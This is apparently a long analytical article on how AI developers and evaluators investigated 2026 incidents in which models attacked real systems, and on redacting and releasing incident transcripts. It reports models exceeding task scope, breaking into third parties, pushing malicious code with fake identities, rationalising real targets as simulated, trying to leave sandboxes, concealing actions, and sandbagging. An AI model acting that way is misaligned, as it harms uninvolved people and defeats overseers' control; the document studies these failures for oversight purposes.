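Another of Anthropic's results may be compatible with the July explanation. After the replays, Anthropic asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The answer was yes in 17 per cent of cases with signs of a real system and 10 per cent of unedited cases, with overlapping error bars. Perhaps the edit led the model to mention that the target could be real without making it expect to harm anyone. If so, the test distinguished between the two explanations less clearly than the rise from 11 to 88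 per cent suggests.

Resampling also has more general weaknesses, because the made-up outputs may not resemble real ones and the transcript before the restart already contains the model's earlier decisions. The rates also depend on what the grader counts. In a separate experiment from the same point, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77 per cent of replays after a single turn, compared with 45 per cent here after five. Comparisons between versions are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

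### What other edits revealed

The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. The model already believed the company was real, so it is unsurprising that adding evidence of this made no difference. Evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. The model interacted with the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays with the original transcript. This fell to 23 per cent when Anthropic added a notice on the system forbidding access, and to zero with a more forceful message from the user.

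Anthropic does not give the number of replays, but the percentages are consistent with 48 per version. If so, the 95 per cent intervals are 55 to 80 per cent for the original transcript and 13 to 37 per cent with the notice, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The interval for the zero result extends up to 7 per cent. However, all these replays started from one incident, so running more of them would reveal little about how Opus 4.7 behaves elsewhere.

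Resampling also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten further actions. The model backed away in only 5.5 per cent of replays. When Anthropic started the model's next thought with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14 per cent, so interrupting the model may account for part of the effect.

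The model rarely stopped within ten actions, but it might have stopped later. If every further ten actions had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of ending the run, half of all runs would have ended within about 120 actions. If the model instead stuck to its earlier decisions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that the models did stick to them. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

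The research model also behaved better when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. It then always stopped within four turns of discovering that its target was down. This supports part of the July explanation, because it suggests that a better-designed test could have prevented that attack whatever the model's faults.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations rather than its words. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short written descriptions, and a tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

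Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19 per cent), the written descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The word-based tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Both results are consistent with Mythos 5 having doubts that it did not write down.

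The autoencoder's outputs are weak evidence. Anthropic does not report how often it outputs "real" when there is nothing to find. The autoencoder also described 103 of the 2,430 responses that called the model's actions harmless as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that the model was writing an argument for continuing in those responses, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

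For the research model, Anthropic found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would stop and then continued. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model did stop, and treated this as a check on the result. How useful this check is depends on how many such answers there were. If there were only 15, the remainder of the 225 answers, there was a 48 per cent chance of finding no signs even if they were equally common in both groups.

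### Rebuilding the situation

To study more than a handful of runs, Anthropic built simulated scenarios with the same main features. In one, a capture-the-flag task has no solution within its stated scope, and an AI auditor simulates the internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. It reports 150 runs, apparently for each model. Another scenario used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing its sandbox's boundary.

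| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out for doing poorly in the capture-the-flag task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better, as Anthropic says, but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Chance could account for some of the gap with the Opus 4 models. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 performed worse than all its other production models in every replication, but in its own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

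A third scenario imitated the attack on Hugging Face in simplified form. None of these eight models carried it out.

One objection to testing the explanation with a replication is that the replication is itself a simulation. In the capture-the-flag scenario, every run with a severely harmful action also contained a statement by the model that at least part of the situation was fake. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots. Such statements were false during the real incident but true in the replication, so a model that made them in the replication may have been reasoning well.

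Anthropic accepts that it cannot remove this problem. It adds that its auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed environment. It also argues that a model should not treat harmful actions as acceptable just because it thinks it is in a simulation, since it may be unable to tell. The newer models also took severe actions less often even when they concluded that the environment was fake. Both points have some merit, but neither shows how often a model would attack if it believed its environment was real.

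Anthropic partly got round the objection by giving other models the transcripts of the real incidents and letting them take the next step. When the replay started at the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85 per cent of the time. But when Opus 5 took over from the research model, it almost always went ahead. This method uses real outputs from the internet, but each model has to continue from decisions that another model made.

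Later tests suggest further improvement. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reported on Siren, a test that Anthropic published on November 24, in which models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 improperly used outside resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. These scenarios are also artificial, and the rates do not estimate how often the models do this in everyday use.

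### Looking for the cause in training

An explanation of one decision does not explain why the model had the tendency behind it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task has a flaw, the model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. On August 31, Anthropic reported that it had deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model then left its sandbox and attacked other systems. The experiment shows that cheating in training can cause such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

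For the September assessment, Anthropic measured biased reasoning directly. It ran each model 60 times on scenarios designed to provoke it, and an AI grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Opus 4.7 and several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, yet Opus 4.7 took far fewer harmful actions in the capture-the-flag scenario. Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, therefore cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 did so badly in that scenario.

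Anthropic also searched the training records, where AI classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0 per cent of late ones. If training had been rewarding the habit, the rate should have risen. In certain computer tasks early in training, Mythos 5 was far more likely than other models to justify reckless or dishonest acts by saying the environment was simulated, but this rate had fallen sharply by the end. Opus 5 ended training with a slightly higher rate of this than Mythos 5 but behaved better in the replications.

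The most informative comparison was between two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained from the same midpoint. One received more training on tasks in which the right response to an obstacle is to accept failure. It averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training. It had preferred that model partly because employees found it more usable.

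Even this does not isolate the cause. Anthropic originally chose between two versions, and the one it released was also trained with a reward that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. That reward might itself teach a model not to stop and ask. Anthropic concluded that it could not find a single root cause.

Outsiders had questioned the strength of such assessments before. Redwood Research agreed with Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model probably had no unknown dangerous tendencies, but argued that Anthropic had often relied on weak evidence that its tests would have detected them. In September, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, which makes Redwood's criticism harder to dismiss.

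### Which tests an outsider can repeat

Most of these tests require sampling access, which is permission to run the model on inputs that the evaluator chooses.

| Test | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing the reasoning with the actions | Transcripts that include the raw chain of thought |
| Judging outputs out of context | Transcripts, and sampling access to find out what the original model could recognise |
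| Follow-up questions | Transcripts, and sampling access that allows a restart in the middle of a run |
| Resampling with edited evidence | The same, with permission to edit outputs and sometimes the model's own reasoning |
| Simulated replication | Sampling access and a simulated environment |
| Interpretability | The model's activations and tools for reading them |
| Search for causes in training | Training records and intermediate versions of the model, and retraining to test a cause |

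Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of that incident. Repeating the experiments is harder, because only approved organisations can use Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the public version, Fable, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. But Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked each of the three main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, so an ordinary user could not restart the model from action 67.

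In July, Anthropic said that the review it was discussing with METR would include sampling access. Anthropic did not mention sampling when it described the signed agreement in September. An evaluator without sampling access could still ask for the replays, the edits and the instructions to the AI graders. It could then regrade the replays and look for mistakes, but it could not try an edit that Anthropic had not thought of.

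### When an outside body ran its own tests

UK AISI had access to Mythos 5. In late July, during one of the institute's own cyber tests, the model attacked a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain what the model did there.

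Both organisations then investigated and published their results on October 23. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reported that the model attacked in 83 per cent of replays, but in 13 per cent when Anthropic edited its notes before the attack began to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent if Anthropic added evidence that the people were real. The pattern resembles the momentum effect in the PyPI incident.

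Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* gives a range of 0 to 13 per cent for three other models at the same point and does not mention the warning. The two 13s may be a coincidence, or one of the writers may have confused two experiments.

UK AISI's own tests were more worrying. As Kumari describes them, Mythos 5 kept attacking even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and it often acknowledged the harm when asked. In the PyPI experiments, telling the model outright that the target was real had stopped it from publishing its package by the original route. Either the two situations differ in some important way or the result depends heavily on how and when the model receives the information. Anthropic's experiments on its own incidents could not have revealed this discrepancy.

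The two organisations also disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's September figures offer some evidence against the second explanation, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they wrote that the environment was simulated. If awareness made them behave well, those should have been their best runs. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and it may react differently to a simulated hacking exercise than to a test of its own conduct. An evaluator with sampling access could remove the signs of a test from the transcript and see whether the newer models then behave worse.

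## Redacting transcripts and releasing them to the public

Anthropic and UK AISI could disagree about the newer models because both had the evidence. Anyone else who wants to judge the dispute needs at least the transcripts, which contain material that could hurt people if published unredacted. Developers therefore redact transcripts before release by removing or paraphrasing some of this material, but in doing so they can also remove evidence that would prove their own account wrong.

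### What outsiders can do with a transcript

For a month after July 30, Anthropic's public position was that its incidents were mainly operational failures. Outsiders could check this only against a few phrases of the models' reasoning that Anthropic had picked. With the Mythos 5 transcript, they could have gone through the 1,881 actions and counted how often the model noticed signs that it was on the real internet, and seen how it explained them away. Some readers would probably have reached the harsher view that Anthropic took in September before Anthropic did.

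Publishing details also helps readers find mistakes. In July, Anthropic wrote that the malicious package had been available for roughly an hour. Anyone who compared that post with the September assessment could have spotted the wrong figure, which Anthropic corrected a day later.

Other researchers can also reuse the data. Developers can now test their own monitors on the run that one of Anthropic's monitors got wrong. They can also give a different model the transcript up to just before a harmful decision and see what that model does next, as Anthropic did with several of its own models.

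Publishing such material also gives critics evidence to use against the developer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is based on Anthropic's own reports. One of them disclosed that Anthropic had accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function, the program that scores a model during training. A model whose score depends on its reasoning can learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model intends. Developers will publish less if they expect only criticism in return. The author also thanks Anthropic for reporting enough to allow outside scrutiny and encourages it to continue.

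### What publication can harm

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave two reasons for redacting text: it would make misuse easier, or it was commercially sensitive. A transcript of a real attack also contains other people's secrets, so redacting it requires additional reasons. In every case, the redactor should remove only what is necessary to prevent the harm.

**Victims.** In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model counted 433 users of a real company's application, downloaded their email addresses and copied chat histories. Readers don't need these people's names to judge the model, so replacing them with labels would remove almost nothing useful. The company's name is harder to remove because the fictional target had nearly the same name. The redactor would have to take out both, even from the opening instructions. Readers then couldn't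 judge how easy it was to confuse the two, which matters for deciding whether the model made an honest mistake. A note on how the names differed (by one letter, say) would restore most of that information. The redactor would also have to look for error messages and quoted web pages that people could search for online to identify the company.

A record of a successful break-in shows readers where the weakness is. When Anthropic published its July disclosure, it had reached only two of the three affected organisations, and neither of them had noticed the intrusion. The redactor can hold back the relevant passages until the owner has fixed the weakness. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days before they publish. Readers then only have to wait for the text, provided that the developer names a date for restoring it. Without a date, a temporary removal can easily become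 permanent.

Working code and exact commands in a transcript can help another attacker, although how much depends on the attack. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, whereas OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. The redactor can cut the code and state briefly what each action was for and whether it worked. Readers can then follow events, but they can't judge how skilled the model was and have to trust the redactor's description. Cutting the code also has a small benefit for readers who use AI to analyse the transcript, because it should trigger the AI's safety filters less often. According to The Record, these filters on frontier models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack on its own systems, and it had to run an open-weight model instead.

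Publishing transcripts could expose trade secrets. A competitor could train a model to imitate the reasoning text, or search the text for clues about how the developer trained its own model. Imitation takes a great deal of text, so a cap on the total amount released should prevent it, and the cap need not be very low. A clue can be a single number, which the redactor can replace with a range. Readers lose little from this unless a conclusion depends on the exact number. They lose more from a tight cap, because they see only the passages that somebody selected.

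Publishing the transcript of a solved capture-the-flag task could spoil the task for future tests, because the transcript is a worked solution that may end up in training data. Removing only the flag would leave the solution in place, and removing the steps as well would leave little to read. The evaluator can instead retire the task or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers identify the document and exclude it from their training data. The string protects the task only if developers look for it. Mythos 5's run timed out, so its transcript reveals less than a successful run's would have, although Anthropic thinks the model's plan may have been the intended solution.

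Publication can also spoil tests of behaviour. Anthropic now runs simulated versions of the 2026 incidents on its models before release. A model trained on accounts of those incidents may recognise the scenario and behave well for that reason. Redacting the transcript would not prevent this, because the published assessment already describes the scenario.

### The Mythos 5 transcript

On July 30, Anthropic promised to publish a "lightly redacted" transcript of the PyPI incident "within the next week", or by August 6. On August 31, Anthropic was still analysing the incident. It released the transcript with the full assessment on September 9, almost five weeks late.

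Anthropic may have delayed the transcript so that it could release its analysis at the same time. The analysis is useful, but the delay meant that nobody outside Anthropic could judge the transcript before learning Anthropic's view. Outside readers, like the people who check an AI scanner's work, should be able to judge a transcript before they know the verdict.

Anthropic announced the release in one sentence, with links to a copy on GitHub and to a PDF. It did not say there what it had removed or how it had marked the removals. The excerpts quoted in the assessment, which give some idea of its approach, still contain the names of large services such as Stripe. In an excerpt from the research model's run, [SVC-1] replaces the name of another service. Elsewhere, [host] replaces the address of a machine, and {the company} replaces the name of Opus 4.7's victim. The number in [SVC-1] suggests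 that a service has the same label wherever it appears, but readers cannot assume that [host] always refers to the same machine.

Light redaction is particularly important for this transcript because the main dispute is whether Mythos 5 had good reason to think the internet was simulated. Much of the evidence consists of details such as domain names, payment pages and security certificates. According to Anthropic, the model dismissed genuine certificates partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued them. Readers need the names of those authorities to judge whether that was reasonable, and the names are already public and publishing them would harm nobody.

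Replacing names can also ruin an experiment. When Anthropic gave the real company in the research model's transcript an invented name, or made other identifying details look fake, the share of replays in which the model backed away fell from 5.5 per cent to zero. Chance may explain some of this drop, but a label such as [SVC-1] could well lead a model to treat its surroundings as artificial. Even a realistic invented name may not solve the problem, since the model could have learned about the real company in training. An outsider who restarts a model from a redacted transcript should therefore expect somewhat different behaviour, and an evaluator should insist on the unredacted version.

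Redaction also limits what readers can learn about the damage. If one of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to an ordinary programmer instead of a security company, the incident was more serious than Anthropic thought. Readers would need the systems' addresses to check who owned them, but publishing the addresses could embarrass the company whose scanner leaked its credentials, or expose it to further attacks. METR could check the owners without publishing the addresses.

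Published outside analyses of the transcript are hard to find. The headline of Stan's article, for example, is about the scan of 481 million transcripts rather than the transcript Anthropic released. The lack of published objections only weakly supports Anthropic's reading, because working through a run this long takes days and few people have a reason to do it. Developers who want outside scrutiny may have to request or pay for it, as well as publish the file.

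In July, Anthropic withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations and said it would work to release them once it could. By September 9, it had notified everyone affected and could have asked for their consent, but it announced the release of only the Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders therefore cannot check, for example, Anthropic's statement that the four Opus 4.7 runs were largely similar. To its credit, Anthropic published the transcript it found most worrying as evidence about a model's behaviour, when it could have begun with the transcript of the research model, which eventually stopped by itself.

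### Thirty quotations from the Hugging Face agents

METR published a report with short quotations rather than full transcripts. The private version contained over 100 snippets of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly braces. Where METR was unsure what part of a snippet meant, it put its interpretation in angle brackets. Marking the two differently is good practice, because readers could otherwise mistake a guess for a faithful summary.

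Paraphrasing can hide an agent's tone, as two snippets about finding the other agents show. One quotes the agent directly: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The other paraphrases an agent's observation that it could see traces of other users and that this was important. Readers of the paraphrase can't tell whether the agent was excited, alarmed or neither. METR reports that agents often showed great excitement on finding the board, but readers have few raw quotations to check this against.

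It is unclear what OpenAI gained from such a low limit. Another 70 snippets as short as the ones METR printed would be almost useless for training a competitor's model, and OpenAI could have removed any particular secret they contained. A fixed limit does save the two sides from arguing over every sentence, and it does less damage if the evaluator chooses the quotations.

OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some quantities, including detail about the length of the transcripts. The agent appears throughout as PHASEONE[big], so readers can still follow what it did. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. If METR had blacked out the name, readers would not have known that so much of the activity came from one agent.

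The meaning of the brackets is not always clear. One quotation, which has no curly braces and so should be raw, reads "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". METR explains its curly braces and angle brackets but not its square brackets, so the words inside them might clarify an obscure phrase or hide a technical term. Curly braces mark a paraphrase in METR's report but a replaced name in Anthropic's assessment. Developers and evaluators could avoid this confusion by agreeing on one set of marks and printing the key beside the first redaction.

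### What the redaction summary statement covers

METR states in a redaction summary on the first page of its report that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI had tried to agree on wording to describe the redactions. From the summary, readers can tell whether METR thought the report was missing anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe.

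This assurance is valuable because readers might otherwise suspect that OpenAI had removed a damaging finding without trace. OpenAI could have hidden such a finding only if METR had endorsed a false statement. The assurance depends on METR having been free to publish a less favourable statement, which the contract would determine.

The statement leaves several possibilities open. The redactions noted in the report may be important. There may also be unmarked redactions that METR considered minor but that a reader with different interests might consider important. "Our conclusions" are the answers to the seven agreed questions, so a deleted remark about how OpenAI had trained the agents might not count, even if it explained a lot. The statement also covers only what OpenAI removed from METR's text, not evidence that METR never received.

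It also does not cover changes other than redactions. METR revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Such a revision could move a finding from the first page to a footnote, where fewer people would read it. METR at least disclosed that it had made these revisions.

A longer statement could answer more of these questions. For example, it could report that the developer made 41 redactions, 29 to protect trade secrets and 12 to protect third parties, and that the evaluator would have kept five of the removed passages. It could add that two of those five concern the agents' reasoning, but that neither would change the answer to any agreed question. Such a statement would show readers how much is missing, why, and where the two sides disagreed, without revealing any secrets.

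### One extract, redacted three ways

Suppose again that the museum task's network has a gap and the model has reached the website of the real Quillbury Museum. The transcript continues as follows.

| Line | Time | Original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Reasoning: The old opening hours at Quillbury Museum may hold the flag. |
| 2 | 10:03 | Action: open the Quillbury Museum opening-hours page. |
| 3 | 10:03 | Output: "Questions? Ask our caretaker, Dana Pell." |
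| 4 | 10:05 | Reasoning: The task never mentioned Dana Pell. This could be a real museum. |
| 5 | 10:06 | Action: open the bookings page. |
| 6 | 10:06 | Output: "2 p.m., Oakhill School, 28 children." |
| 7 | 10:08 | Reasoning: A real museum would have bookings like this. Still, clearing the slot might reveal the flag. |
| 8 | 10:09 | Action: cancel the 2 p.m. booking. |
| 9 | 10:09 | Output: "Cancelled. We have emailed Oakhill School and Dana Pell." |
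| 10 | 10:11 | Reasoning: No flag. I should restore the booking before Dana Pell notices. |

The developer wants to protect the museum, the school and the caretaker. It could black out the details that identify them, replace those details with consistent placeholders, or paraphrase the extract. The first two options would keep the extract's times.

| Line | Blacked out | Placeholders | Paraphrase |
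|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning: The old opening hours at ████ may hold the flag. | Reasoning: The old opening hours at [MUSEUM-1] may hold the flag. | {The flag may be in the museum's old opening hours.} |
| 2 | Action: open the ████ opening-hours page. | Action: open the [MUSEUM-1] opening-hours page. | {Opens a page on the museum's site.} |
| 3 | Output: "Questions? Ask ████." | Output: "Questions? Ask our caretaker, [STAFF-1]." | {The page gives a contact.} |
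| 4 | Reasoning: The task never mentioned ████. This could be a real museum. | Reasoning: The task never mentioned [STAFF-1]. This could be a real museum. | {The task does not mention this person. The museum may be real.} |
| 5 | Action: open the bookings page. | Action: open the bookings page. | {Opens the bookings.} |
| 6 | Output: "2 p.m., ████." | Output: "2 p.m., [SCHOOL-1], 20 to 30 children." | {There is a booking for the afternoon.} |
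| 7 | Reasoning: A real museum would have bookings like this. Still, clearing the slot might reveal the flag. | Reasoning: A real museum would have bookings like this. Still, clearing the slot might reveal the flag. | {The booking looks realistic. Clearing it might reveal the flag.} |
| 8 | Action: cancel the 2 p.m. booking. | Action: cancel the 2 p.m. booking. | {Cancels the booking.} |
| 9 | Output: "Cancelled. We have emailed ████ and ████." | Output: "Cancelled. We have emailed [SCHOOL-1] and [STAFF-1]." | {The site confirms and sends notices.} |
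| 10 | Reasoning: No flag. I should restore the booking before ████ notices. | Reasoning: No flag. I should restore the booking before [STAFF-1] notices. | {No flag. The booking should go back.} |

A reviewer would want to know what the model intended, in what order things happened, and what harm it did.

| Question | Blacked out | Placeholders | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: just before it cancelled the booking, did the model still think the museum might be real? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
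| Intent: did it want to hide what it had done? | Yes, but from whom is unclear | Yes, from the caretaker | No sign of this |
| Sequence: had the site already told that person? | Unclear | Yes, two minutes earlier | Unclear |
| Harm: whom did the cancellation affect? | Unclear | A school group of 20 to 30 children | Unclear |
| Harm: did the visit go ahead? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The paraphrase does the most damage because two small changes remove most of the evidence against the model, though whoever wrote it may have been honest. "Realistic" is a fair summary of line 7, but it could equally describe a good imitation of a museum. In line 10, the paraphrase keeps the plan to restore the booking but omits the wish to do it before the caretaker notices.

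The placeholders preserve far more, but the redactor has to assign them carefully. Both museums are [MUSEUM-1] here because the model saw the same name for both. If the redactor had called the real museum [MUSEUM-2], readers could see at line 2 that the model was on the wrong site, and might blame it for missing something it could not see. Placeholders also make it easier to identify people. A parent who knew which school had lost its visit that afternoon could identify [SCHOOL-1] and then find the caretaker. Black bars reveal less here because they do not link one line to another.

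None of the three versions shows whether the children got to see the museum. To find out, somebody has to ring the school, so they need its name.

### Releasing the record in tiers

In a tiered release, the developer gives the full record to an evaluator and a redacted version to the public, and the evaluator signs a statement describing how the two differ. This lets the evaluator check details with outside parties, such as a school named in the full record, and still lets the public debate the model's reasoning.

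The 2026 cases include parts of this arrangement. In the OpenAI case, the evaluator had unredacted transcripts and signed a one-sentence account of the redactions, but the public received a report instead of a redacted record. In the Anthropic case, the public has one transcript and METR has an agreement to access the rest, but Anthropic's September announcement did not include an evaluator's account of what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic came closer to the third part with its risk report on Mythos Preview, when it showed internal and some external reviewers the unredacted text and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

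The signed account should also include a hash of the full record, so people can check later that nobody has altered the record. The evaluator should hash the whole record rather than each removed name. Otherwise, anyone could hash a list of company names and see which ones matched.

A tiered release still requires the public to trust an evaluator it did not choose. It also makes the evaluator's computers a tempting target, because they hold details of successful attacks. Removing working passwords even from the evaluator's copy of the transcripts is a sensible precaution, since nobody needs them to judge a model.

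The amount of text is a more serious problem. Suppose a victim's name occurs 200 times in a transcript and the redaction software has an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each occurrence. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the name will probably be disclosed. In practice, a simple search finds every exact copy, and the danger comes from misspellings, abbreviations and names inside code. A person can look for these in one transcript but not in the 1,300 from the Hugging Face incident. In a case that large, the developer could release perhaps 20 transcripts, some drawn at random and some picked by the evaluator, and list the rest.

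A developer might also use the first tier as an excuse to neglect the second, arguing that an evaluator has already seen everything. But METR's researchers had to leave some of their AI agents' analysis unread. A public record would let others examine what the evaluator had to skip.

### Who should decide disputed removals

OpenAI had the final say over non-public information in METR's report. This arrangement is simple and probably makes developers more willing to give evaluators access, but it lets the developer remove criticism by calling it a trade secret. Giving the evaluator the final say would also cause problems, because the evaluator may not recognise what a competitor could learn from a passage and would not suffer the losses if attackers used it.

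Who decides on a redaction should depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. Victims should decide whether to reveal their own identity. Hugging Face had itself reported the attack on its systems, so METR had no reason to hide the company's name. Victims should also be able to delay the release of details about a weakness, up to a fixed date. A developer that wants to remove a trade secret should have to say what kind of secret it is and offer a substitute, such as a range in place of a number.

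If the evaluator still objects because the passage matters to a conclusion, someone else who can read both versions should decide within a couple of weeks. That person might come from a government body such as CAISI, or from UK AISI if the case didn't arise from its own tests. Until then, the passage should stay out of the public version, because the developer cannot withdraw it once people have copied it. The public version should mark the gap as disputed.

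## Standing arrangements and the right to publish

OpenAI and METR negotiated the terms of the Hugging Face investigation after the attack and extended them twice during the work. A standing arrangement sets most terms in advance and continues beyond any one incident. By November 2026 there were two main kinds. In a risk-report review, an outside evaluator examines a developer's written case for the safety of its models. In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems and employees. Neither kind has focused on cyber scores so far, but both raise the same questions about what an evaluator may see and publish.

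### Reviewing a written argument

The first risk report METR reviewed was Anthropic's pilot report of summer 2025. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might take on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. The report examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as tampering with the training data of future models, and gave three general reasons to doubt that Opus 4 would succeed. The model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

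METR saw much more than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its internal teams, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

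METR then followed up on points the documents left open. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how it had dealt with a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it. Other evaluators could ask this last question too, because an honest developer can answer it in a sentence and a false answer would be hard to explain later as a misunderstanding.

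Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any removed passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report. It found that Anthropic had removed small amounts of technical detail, mostly about training and the differences between models, and had marked every gap in the text. METR judged the redactions justified on balance.

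This verdict is more informative than the one-sentence redaction summary in the Hugging Face report, because METR said separately whether the removals were legitimate and whether they mattered. A few did matter, because METR needed the missing information to judge the models' abilities. Anthropic had withheld an estimate of how much more effective compute (a measure of training effort that allows for better algorithms) it had used for Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that this information should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise it, and the final report disclosed that METR had received it. The public therefore knows that the estimate exists, but has to trust METR that Opus 4.1 was similar enough for the report's conclusions to apply.

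METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated in the report and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not pursue a complex harmful plan without leaving evidence in its reasoning. METR replied that a model might act on misaligned goals without reasoning about them in writing, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and still agreed that the overall risk was low.

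One of METR's minor objections applies to any test of what a model can do. Anthropic thought a model would gain little from sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), because people would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities to cause harm. METR answered that a model might sandbag while it waited for a better opportunity. A developer that treats a low cyber score as reassuring also assumes that the model had little to gain from sandbagging.

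The review also changed the report before anyone outside saw it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had been dropped, partly because Anthropic had dealt with them. This presumably improved the report, but readers of the final review cannot tell how weak the first draft was. A developer whose argument was sound from the start could receive no better a review than one that needed METR to repair its argument.

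### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's list of posts shows four more reviews of Anthropic's reports by early November 2026:

- March 12: the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6
- May 8: the section on automated research and development in the February risk report
- October 20: the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in the August risk report
- November 5: the section on automated research and development in the August risk report

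The last three each cover a single section. A reviewer can examine one section in more depth than a whole report, but its verdict then applies only to that section. A developer could truthfully advertise a report as "externally reviewed" even if no outsider had reviewed most of its pages.

In May, METR was much more critical than it had been in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about internal use of its model, and METR considered the survey too small and its answer options too coarse. METR also criticised the survey's framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that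 Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it.

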